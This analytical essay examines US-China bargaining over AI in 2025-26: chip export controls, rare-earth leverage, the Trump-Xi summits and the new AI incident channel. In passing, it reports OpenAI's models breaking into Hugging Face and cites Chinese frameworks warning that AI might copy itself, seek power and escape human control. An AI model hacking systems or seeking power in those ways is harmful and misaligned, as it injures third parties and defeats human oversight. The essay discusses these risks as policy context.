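American pressure brought Beijing to bargain. China negotiated in Geneva a month after the tariffs passed 100 per cent, and suspended its October controls three weeks after Trump threatened another 100 per cent. But Chinese counter-coercion was at least as effective, and helped make Washington retreat on chip software, the Affiliates Rule and, if Lutnick is right, the H20. Beijing conceded mostly when Washington conceded too, and often answered a new American measure with one of its own. That is closer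 to the spiral model than to the deterrence model, although two governments that can hurt each other can agree to a truce without either being frightened.

Beijing's response to the return of the H20 fits the deterrence model better. By September 2025 China's internet regulator was telling companies not to buy Nvidia's chips. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* thought Beijing was using the prospect of a summit to extract further concessions, and had given Washington little or nothing in return for earlier ones. But if Washington allowed H20 sales in exchange for magnets, Beijing had already met its side of the deal.

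China has shown that it can retaliate, which makes it harder to force it into an AI risk agreement. In the earlier invented example, Beijing would accept an offer it distrusted to escape a penalty of 0.85. If it now believes there is a 60 per cent chance that cutting off magnet exports would get the penalty lifted anyway, the penalty has to be about 2.1 to have the same effect, ignoring any harm the cut-off would do to China.

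The same power to retaliate could help an agreement last. In the example of an American government with a wide lead, Washington gained 2 by cheating, while Beijing had a 30 per cent chance of catching it and could then inflict a loss of only 3. If Beijing could inflict a loss of 6.7, Washington would comply. Rare earths might give Beijing that extra leverage for some years. CSIS reports that the main American producer expected to make 1,000 tonnes of the most common type of rare-earth magnet by the end of 2025, while China had made 138,000 tonnes in 2018.

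### What China learned from Phase One

Another contributor to ChinaFile traces Beijing's confidence to the Phase One trade deal of 2020, which ended the worst of the tariff war in Trump's first term. China promised to buy huge amounts of American goods and accepted most of the more than 50 pages of commitments on technology transfer, farm trade and intellectual property. The planned second phase never began. In the contributor's view, China learned to rely less on the American market, find other trading partners and prepare ways other than tariffs to hurt American companies. When tariffs returned in 2025, China bought soybeans from Brazil and Argentina and held back magnet exports.

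The terms of the two deals support this view. Phase One consisted largely of Chinese promises, while the Busan truce consisted mainly of matching suspensions. But China already knew before Phase One that it could use rare earths as leverage. It had cut off exports to Japan in 2010 over a fishing boat dispute, and Biden's chip controls later gave it another strong reason to prepare.

*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a China Focus student essay, summarises the political scientist William Norris's more general explanation, which is that economic pressure succeeds when the sender needs the trade less than the target does, the target can't buy elsewhere, and the demand is small enough to grant. China's rare-earth licences met all three conditions reasonably well, since Beijing wanted Washington to drop measures only weeks or months old. Trump's tariffs met them poorly, because importers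 could shift to other countries and his demands were broad. Chip controls meet the second condition better, because American chips are hard to replace. A demand that China accept permanent inferiority in AI would not meet the third.

### H200 chips and Beijing's reluctance to buy

A month after the truce, Trump offered China the H200, a better chip than the H20, which Lutnick had dismissed as Nvidia's fourth-best. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that this route also let the government collect its tariff on the sales.

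By May, Washington had cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or about 750,000 in total. But none had arrived by 25 May, according to Fudan University, and in July an American trade official said very few had. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported on 19 September that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips.

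Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, less than a third of what it had once expected from the H20 in a single quarter. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them. The company also left China out of its next forecast for data-centre revenue (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" that were changing its market (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*). Huang had left the company the week before, and Washington had announced its rule on overseas data centres the previous day.

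Good evidence supports Trump's explanation that the slow start was due to China wanting to develop its own chips. Chinese companies supplied more than 41 per cent of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, and DeepSeek V4 can run on Huawei chips. Keeping H200s out left more of the market to domestic suppliers. Lutnick also gave Beijing a reason to refuse them by saying on television that Washington should sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", as Fortune (2025) reported. But a strict policy of self-reliance doesn't explain the $2.4 billion in sales. Beijing may have been rationing imports, letting companies buy only what domestic producers couldn't supply.

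The Fudan analysts put more weight on the terms of sale. They thought that testing in the United States raised fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and that accepting the conditions would recognise Washington's authority over the supply chain. They wrote that China was unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on an unreliable supply. The H20 had already shown how quickly permission could change, and Nvidia's withdrawal in November confirmed the worry, even though neither government had ordered it. Distrust can also explain the autumn purchases, because a buyer who expects the supply to end has reason to stock up.

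Beijing may also have been bargaining. ChinaFile's contributor suspected in 2025 that China was pressuring Nvidia to gain leverage over Huang, who seemed to have influence with Trump. Beijing could also refuse one chip to hold out for a better one. Sales rose in the same quarter as Xi's visit to Washington, which would fit a bargain, but there is no evidence of an American concession on chips that would explain the change. The evidence better supports self-reliance and distrust as explanations, though they are hard to separate because an unreliable supplier is a reason to become self-reliant.

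### Can commercial sales test chips for safety?

The H200 licences required nothing from Beijing on AI risk. To test whether chip access can be traded for safety commitments, Washington would have to ask for a commitment that Beijing had previously refused, make licences conditional on it, and be able to check compliance. It is also unclear whether Beijing helped negotiate the H200 arrangement. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes it as a deal between the two governments, while Technopolis News attributes it to Huang and Trump.

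The sales give a rough idea of how much Beijing values such chips. Sebastian Mallaby's proposal to offer looser controls as an incentive works only if China wants what Washington is offering. Beijing's hesitation over H200s that were already for sale suggests that the chips alone would not persuade it to accept verified limits on AI development. A safety agreement could, however, drop the tariff and the testing in America, which would make the chips more attractive.

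The London deal is a better model for trading chips for safety measures. Washington named the controls it would lift, China knew what it had to deliver first, and the exchange took days instead of years. Beijing could also take back most of what it gave up by slowing rare earth export licences again. Inspections of Chinese data centres would be a much larger concession, but Washington could try the same method with a smaller one, such as publishing safety test results.

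Chip sales can affect the AI talks even when Washington attaches no safety demand to them. The Fudan analysts called chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in the dialogue, so Chinese observers may judge American safety proposals partly by what happens to chip licences. But Washington has already used some of its leverage for other purposes. It gave up the H20 ban at least partly for magnets and allowed H200 sales in return for revenue, and while those sales continued it could not have offered the same concessions again in return for safety commitments. Now that Nvidia has stopped shipping, Beijing might again value a dependable supply, but Washington would have to persuade Nvidia to sell and convince Beijing that the supply would last.

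## The three Trump–Xi summits of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at each of their three meetings in 2026. Washington had eased some of its pressure on China before the first meeting and added to it before the other two, so comparing the meetings gives a rough idea of how Beijing behaves with and without new pressure.

| Summit | American pressure beforehand | Official AI talks | Published result on AI |
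|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | Truce in force, some H200 sales allowed | None | Agreement to hold talks |
| Washington, 23–25 September | Distillation charges, threatened sanctions, curbs on minerals and universities | New York, 20 September | SI Dialogue and AI incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 18–19 November | New rule on overseas data centres, 16 November | Round due in November, unclear whether it met | Promise of more cooperation |

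### Beijing in May

Bessent gave the plainest official argument for negotiating from strength on 14 May, during the Beijing summit. He told CNBC that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI, and that he didn't think there would be talks if China were leading. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the two governments planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models. Bessent wanted to build American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

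Bessent's explanation accounts only for China's interest in talks, though a country that is behind does have an extra reason to want limits on the leader. The United States wanted talks while it was ahead, partly because Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious software flaws. The Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to patch theirs. China might also have wanted safety talks for its own protection if it had been ahead. If Bessent is right, Beijing should lose interest as it catches up, but it showed no sign of this in July, when Kimi K3 came out about three months behind the best public American models.

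Chinese commentators claimed the reverse in July, according to Asia Times: that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Each side readily believed that the other was negotiating out of weakness, so neither claim is convincing without other evidence.

Neither government's record supports claims that Trump and Xi signed an AI safety pact in Beijing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and new boards for trade and investment, but nothing on AI. In the *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang talked at length about student exchanges and a visit to the Temple of Heaven but didn't mention AI. Harding (2026) reviewed both texts for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative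 think tank, and listed no AI agreement among the results in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*. On 19 May, the Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue, Xinhua reported.

So Bessent's protocol was still only a plan. According to AI Safety in China, he ranked the coming talks among the summit's three most important achievements and expected them to start within four to eight weeks. The talks started after 18 weeks.

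Beijing agreed to talk when tensions were fairly low. The Busan truce was holding, and Washington was allowing some H200 sales. The older chip controls were still in place, so a supporter of negotiating from strength can argue that they led Beijing to agree. But some Chinese experts had wanted talks for months. In January Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official AI talks to resume, and in February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI.

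In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Triolo wrote that the Beijing summit's central purpose was to reaffirm the Busan promise to avoid major escalation, and that this did not appear to have happened. He feared a cycle in which every control invites retaliation.

### Pressure before the Washington summit

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within days Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build the model. According to The Express Tribune (2026), he also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation, switched between methods of access to avoid detection, and used servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand. The GB300 is much more advanced than any chip China could buy under licence.

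Bessent then wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose conduct amounted to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The administration had earlier considered listing Chinese AI laboratories because of the risks of their open models.

This was conditional pressure in form, because a company could avoid the penalty by not distilling American models, but Beijing had no easy way to respond to it. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the Chinese ministry's spokesperson denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries. The ministry could hardly promise to stop conduct it had denied. In the ring magnet dispute of 1996, Washington had solved a similar problem by letting Beijing change its policy without admitting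 anything.

The distillation charges came as Washington tightened the exemptions that let defence contractors buy critical minerals from adversaries, and planned to bar more Chinese universities from American military research funding. Yang (2026) reports in *Will Donald Trump’s China squeeze for summit leverage actually work?* that Chinese analysts thought these restrictions were a deliberate attempt to build leverage before Xi's visit, and warned that they could sour the meeting.

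The presidents had agreed to the talks in May, and Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed news of the September date on 21 July. That same day, Bessent, who was to lead the American side, said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese companies had built their models on American ones. If Washington wanted leverage, it was not to get the talks started, but pressure might still have changed what Beijing would accept once they began.

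Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist who writes from Shandong, expected the September agreement to change very little. He predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American compromise on export controls. He also thought Trump was being friendly because of the November midterm elections and that Washington would return to containment afterwards. Both predictions look fairly good in hindsight. The agreement had few obligations, and the Commerce Department announced its data-centre rule less than two weeks after the vote, though something other than the end of the midterms may explain that timing.

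China retaliated on 5 August, although not over AI. It tightened export controls on drones and their components, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on a countermeasure list. In China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson blamed repeated restrictions by the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, and called China's response "overall restrained". Analysts quoted in The Star's *Will latest trade ‘speed bump’ slow China-US ties* (2026) thought that only a major action, or a breach of the other side's core interests, could stop the September summit.

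Meanwhile, Beijing was considering its own controls on model weights, training data and chip designs, according to *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026). Controls on weights would achieve part of what Mallaby wants Washington to get in exchange for chips, without Washington having to supply them. But Beijing might design the controls to keep Chinese technology from American competitors while leaving dangerous models available to everyone else.

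### The first AI talks

The first official AI talks of Trump's presidency took place in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer represented the United States. The state news agency's report, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in one sentence at the end. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed four days later that this was the first dialogue.

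McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander had all wanted to keep AI safety apart from disputes over chips and trade, but the two governments combined them. Bessent, who negotiated over tariffs and had threatened sanctions on Chinese AI companies in July, now proposed that each side notify the other about AI incidents that affect national security. This arrangement makes it easy to trade one issue for another, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs can delay talks about dangerous models.

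Trump seemed to want little from the talks. On the morning of 24 September, he posted that AI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that this was China's position too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted the gap between Trump's public position and what his Treasury secretary was proposing in private.

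Roytburg also reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests that week, but the announced outcomes did not include them. As with the 2024 nuclear pledge, Beijing accepted an AI agreement without getting relief from chip controls.

The two governments published their accounts in September, at the end of the visit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the American account, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese one. Both provide for a channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, which would next meet in or before November. The White House said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference doesn't affect the substance of the agreement, but American officials in the 1990s sometimes announced more than Beijing had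 promised about missiles, so it is a small reminder to check any American account of a Chinese commitment against Beijing's own.

Neither announcement included the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent had described in May, which would have required the most from Chinese developers. The two sides did agree on the less demanding incident channel. Beijing may have resisted the protocol, or the negotiators may have run out of time.

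The channel needs several more decisions before it can work. Berkowitz noted that the announcement didn't specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. That summer, OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. If they had broken into a Chinese company, Washington would have had to decide whether to warn Beijing, how soon, and whether to name OpenAI. A delay to protect a company's secrets could leave Beijing thinking it was under attack. Xiao had warned in May that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate strike.

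AI was also only part of a larger package. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported a two-month extension of the trade truce, a planned memorandum on military crisis communications, and Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to the White House. Washington was still trying to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels", so China was keeping up some economic pressure while agreeing to the AI channel.

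### The rule on remote computing

On 10 November, a week before he left for Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the new dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended something similar.

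Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese companies abroad. The 132-page rule makes data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories investigate who their customers are, including any indirect owners (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Its stated aim is to make it harder for companies based in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips.

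The rule applies to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that some of the restrictions on access begin at 12 million units of total processing performance, the Commerce Department's measure of computing speed. An H200 chip is rated at roughly 15,800, so the threshold would be about 760 H200s. A Chinese company could still rent enough computing power for small experiments, but not enough to train a leading model.

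Advanced chips for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need licences because of the risk of diversion, although none of the five is under an arms embargo. Kratsios had already accused Moonshot of using restricted chips in Thailand. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days, until 14 February 2027, to get the new licences.

Lutnick's department issued the rule without the usual period for public comment. The summit was approaching, but the timing alone does not show that the rule was a negotiating tactic. The US did not make the pressure conditional on Chinese concessions.

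China's Foreign and Commerce ministries both responded on 17 November. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", but also asked it to return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing was applying its own pressure, but would hold back if Washington changed course.

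### Shenzhen

The next day, Xi met Trump at the airport, and the two men hugged briefly. Ng reported that Xi had not met any other foreign leader at the airport since taking power in 2012, although Trump had received him the same way in September. In their talks on 19 November, Xi stressed the need to manage differences, and Trump said they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

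Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, as Thorbecke noted in a later column, but he gave no details. According to China Money Network, the Chinese account included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for what both governments call a constructive relationship of strategic stability.

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but no written statement released after the talks includes this. As quoted by AsiaOne, he later in the interview described the agreement as a ban on autonomous AI in "major military actions", and then as a rule that no major operation should begin without a human. An AI system that chose its own targets in a battle already under way would break the first version but perhaps not the last.

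The 2024 nuclear pledge was much firmer because both governments published it in nearly the same words. Beijing may well have agreed with Bessent's principle in conversation, since Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI. But until Beijing confirms that it agreed, nobody can hold China to the principle or know which version it accepted.

It is unclear whether the November round of the SI Dialogue took place. EconoTimes described it as still due on 17 November, and accounts of the summit describe a meeting between presidents, not a working session of officials on AI. It is also unclear whether China retaliated for the data-centre rule. Its suspension of an export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, was due to expire later that month. Beijing could have retaliated without announcing anything new by letting the ban return.

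### Did the pressure help?

None of the three summits produced a limit on what either country may build. Beijing agreed to talk, to set up a channel that also protects China, and perhaps to a principle about military AI that it already supported. These are low or unverified steps on the ladder of agreements, and they are consistent with both models.

The deterrence model would gain support if pressure had brought a concession that Beijing had previously refused. Washington spent July accusing Chinese companies of distillation and threatening to punish them, but the September announcements contained nothing on distillation or open weights. Washington got a channel that Bessent had proposed and Chinese scholars had also recommended, so it might have got the same result without the threats.

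A simple version of the spiral model fits these events no better. Beijing retaliated in August over other restrictions, but it kept the AI talks and the summit on schedule. In November it received Trump with exceptional warmth two days after a major new chip rule. Triolo's warning about technical talks is still untested because the two sides have hardly begun such talks.

Xi may have stayed friendly because he didn't blame Trump for the new rule. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing attributed the latest controls to divisions within the administration. "Trump is Xi's best option", she said, and China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". The administration was divided enough that Bessent had to play down his differences with Lutnick over chips. But Trump brought Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio to the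 meeting, and their departments had helped draft the controls.

This would also limit the damage to trust. In the earlier invented example, a new chip control reduced Beijing's belief in American sincerity from 50 to 31 per cent, because a sincere government seemed much less likely to impose one. Suppose Beijing thinks that rivalries and scandal in Washington would have led almost any president to impose the control. If the chance of the control is 80 per cent under a sincere government and 90 per cent under one seeking dominance, Beijing's belief falls only to 47 per cent, still above the 43 per cent it needed to accept the agreement.

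Fear of AI itself is another plausible cause of the agreements. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in the DigiChina forum that Beijing first dismissed Mythos as American hype or a pretext for denying China access. It then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed. In June, Washington gave this worry some basis by ordering Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its strongest models. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank in Beijing, cited Mythos in May as an example of risks the two countries should manage together.

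Fear of AI fits the terms of the September agreement better than pressure over chips does. A government that has watched AI systems break into computers wants a way to find out quickly what happened and who was responsible. The idea was also popular outside the two governments. In the week of the summit, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both asked the UN Security Council for a system of shared alerts or incident reports. Fear of AI cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhao and Fu were asking for talks before Mythos appeared. It is also not fully separate from American strength, since American companies built the models that caused the alarm, although the alarm did not depend on new US restrictions on China.

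The Hugging Face incident also gave Chinese negotiators an argument against the restrictions on open-weight models that some Americans want. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, told the Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them for defence. His team fought off the attack with an open-weight Chinese model instead.

The trade truce is another explanation that is just as hard to rule out. The same officials negotiated both trade and AI, and in May analysts at Fudan University had described the trade teams as a relatively stable channel. The leaders also extended the truce at the summit that produced the incident channel. Beijing may have accepted an AI agreement that required few concessions to keep the wider relationship calm, as it seems to have done in 2024.

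The truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, also gave Beijing a reason to wait before retaliating for the November rule. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, two months before the licensing deadline for sales in progress. On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as caught between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly, with a middle path most likely. After the H20 reversal, Beijing had reason to hope for a bargain over this rule too. Retaliating in November would have used up a threat that might be more useful in Miami. Democrats take over Congress in January and have signalled that they want stricter chip controls, so Xi may have little time left to get a concession from Trump.

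## How Chinese officials and citizens read American pressure

Chinese officials warn that AI could escape human control, and often in the same speech they accuse Washington of using security as an excuse to hold China back. Washington can discount the accusation if officials make it only to win concessions. But if they believe it, American pressure makes it harder for them to trust any safety proposal, as the spiral model predicts.

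American readers often quote one half of these statements and omit the other. In July 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns about superhuman AI, collected encouraging quotations in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It quoted Xi Jinping's call to ensure that AI is "always under human control" but left out his next sentence, in which he opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Someone who wanted to show that Beijing cares only about chips could quote only the second sentence.

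### From the 2023 initiative to Xi's Shanghai speech

Xi introduced China's main proposal on AI on 18 October 2023, in a speech to the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The ministry published the text two days later as the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). It asked developers to ensure AI "always remains under human control" and governments to stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing it. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The text doesn't name the United States, but by then the US government had brought allies into its chip controls.

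China's next major text was much milder. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) notes that Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second in the Communist Party, announced the plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, a few days after the White House released its own. Li warned that countries had to weigh AI development against security risks, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) has 13 points, including risk testing, shared information about threats and an emergency response to them. The closest it comes to a complaint about Washington is the aim to "reduce and remove technology barriers", with no mention of who put them up.

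Ambassador Xie Feng was even milder before the Beijing summit of May 2026. According to AI Safety in China, he told an interviewer that the two countries should run a "race to the top" on safety and "check brakes before setting off". Neither phrase criticises Washington, but an ambassador preparing a summit has good reason to be polite.

Xi himself spoke to the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) called for early warning and emergency response systems and for constant work to "forestall loss of control". In the same paragraph as his main warning about risk, Xi objected to "placing one country's security over that of others". He also offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and celebrated the launch of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization.

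Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing about the speech in DigiChina's *Forum*, called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She was less sure what he meant. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", which can refer to censorship, network security or a preference for Chinese technology. She found no clear sign that the leadership shares Western safety researchers' worry that a very capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended.

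### Yuyuan Tantian before and after the Washington summit

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, gave the bluntest warning when it said that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, Thorbecke reported. On 30 August 2026, three weeks before the first official talks, it also said that Washington had to prove American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before the two sides could hold "substantive" discussions, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). In those discussions, the two sides would have to separate real security threats from mere technological competition.

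The talks went ahead on 20 September, and neither government announced that Washington had met the condition, so the condition looks like an opening bid. But Beijing may have kept to it loosely, by attending without discussing much of substance. According to the account, a person involved on the Chinese side later said that time in New York had been very short, so the two delegations had mostly set out their positions and left specific problems for November.

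By 1 October, CCTV News' *Picking the "Low-Hanging Fruit" of China–US AI Cooperation* (2026) judged the chances of cooperation better than a few months earlier, drawing on interviews with AI researchers and officials around San Francisco. Its "low-hanging fruit" included the AI incident channel and work to keep terrorists from using the most dangerous models. Xiao Qian, who had recommended emergency contacts before the summit, confirmed that both served China's interests. The article also suggested that the two governments agree on how quickly each must report an incident and what should happen if one fails to do so.

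Its remaining objection was to rules that the United States might write without China. It also noted that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety", which usually means preventing accidents, and "security", which usually means protection against enemies. In translation, an American proposal for talks on AI safety can therefore sound like one for talks on AI security, which is the reason Washington gives for its chip controls. Better explanations could ease this kind of suspicion.

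### The Qiushi essay

Qiushi is the Communist Party's theory journal, and party officials are an important part of its readership. On 16 November 2026 it published Qing Yuan (2026), *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, under a byline that gives no post or institution. Qing wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an "intelligence explosion", Qing warned, they might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and could even threaten human survival. Qing added that no country could handle such risks alone.

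According to the blogger jacquesthibs's post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the language on existential risk in Qing's essay the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post also gives several reasons for caution. Some readers take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, some read a Chinese term in it as a looser "burst" of intelligence, and Qing doesn't call for slowing down.

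The essay also states the spiral argument clearly. Qing accused "certain countries" of stretching security to cover all of AI, imposing repeated export controls, and forming small clubs outside the United Nations. As a result, Qing wrote, trust between the great powers had kept falling, and cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment had become hard to advance. Qing proposed starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. If Beijing took this advice literally, it would put off addressing the most dangerous risks in the essay until the two countries had built trust on easier subjects.

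### Texts for foreigners and texts for officials

Governments have reasons to exaggerate to foreigners. A Chinese diplomat might express concern about AI to look responsible, or accuse Washington of bad faith to get chip controls lifted. Many of the statements above were also meant for developing countries that Beijing wants to recruit. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argued in the DigiChina forum that the new Shanghai organisation is a bid to compete with Washington over the rules for AI and to get poorer countries to use Chinese technology. So Beijing's safety proposals also serve its national power, and its complaints about American rules help advertise the Chinese alternative.

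Both themes also appear in statements to domestic audiences, which are a useful check because they bring fewer diplomatic rewards. Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, told the party newspaper People's Daily in July that loss of control was the most concerning type of risk. In the translation by Pekingnology (2026), he described AI that improves itself without human engineers as a stage "that must be avoided", and said there was "little reason to expect more" from the United States at present. According to Arcesati, Xi had raised loss of control in January while discussing future technologies in general at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership. No foreign audience was present, although the party chose which parts of the session to make public.

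State Security Minister Chen Yixin went further on 13 September, writing in a government outlet that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). McGuire hopes such fear of American AI will bring Beijing to accept limits, but it can just as easily lead a security ministry to ask for better defences. Chen, for example, proposed strengthening China's own AI security across the board.

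The domestic texts are public, and their writers know that foreigners read them. Party journals also exist to tell officials what to think, so an essay in one shows which view the party was willing to promote, not necessarily what its leaders say to each other. These texts are therefore moderate evidence that the suspicion is sincere. A government that expressed suspicion only as a negotiating tactic would have little reason to explain it at length to Chinese officials, though it might do so to keep up its bargaining position.

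Chinese writers also accuse Washington of using safety to restrain China and of neglecting safety itself, two accusations that Americans tend to merge. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote in *Who Should Take the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?*, on Qiushi's website, that the American preference for markets over safety could send AI out of control, and that the incident proved it. Zhong also criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that it held back innovation.

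The two complaints can be consistent, since a government might impose rules on its rival that it doesn't impose on its own companies. Yuyuan Tantian assumes this when it demands proof about American audits. Its demand also suggests a form of reassurance that doesn't involve chips. If Washington required its own developers to pass safety tests before releasing a model, it would accept a burden that a government interested only in dominance would rather avoid. But Trump has shown little interest in such rules, and Chinese developers are not well placed to demand them, since half of the leading ones don't report safety results either.

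### Has Beijing paid for its words?

Actions that require some sacrifice are better evidence of officials' views than speeches. In September 2024, China's cyberspace regulator oversaw a safety framework that gave an unusually explicit account of how humans might lose control of AI. According to The Straits Times, the framework warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. A second version, a year later, added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before doing so. In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers have to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's misbehaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions.

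Beijing issued both frameworks before Mythos appeared and before Washington began asking for new talks, so it didn't write them to please American negotiators. The 2024 framework came out during the two-year gap in official AI dialogue. The timing is some of the best evidence that the concern is real.

The frameworks, though, only give guidance about a future danger and don't require any Chinese company to delay a model. The rules on agents burden developers more, but a government that likes to control its technology industry might have written them anyway. In August a senior Foreign Ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. That research doesn't burden developers yet, but a law could eventually be a much stronger sign. If it made companies prove a model safe before release, it would hurt Chinese developers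 in the race with American ones.

Discouraging the release of model weights would have required a greater sacrifice, but Xi again encouraged open source in Shanghai. Schaefer nevertheless expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. If those rules keep a competitive model off the market, they will be stronger evidence of Beijing's priorities than anything in Qiushi.

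If distrust was part of the reason Beijing held up the H200 chips, it has given up more because of its suspicion than because of its concern. A government that only pretended to distrust Washington would have taken the chips while it could. But Beijing could distrust American technology and still be fairly open to an incident channel.

### Does the wording follow the pressure?

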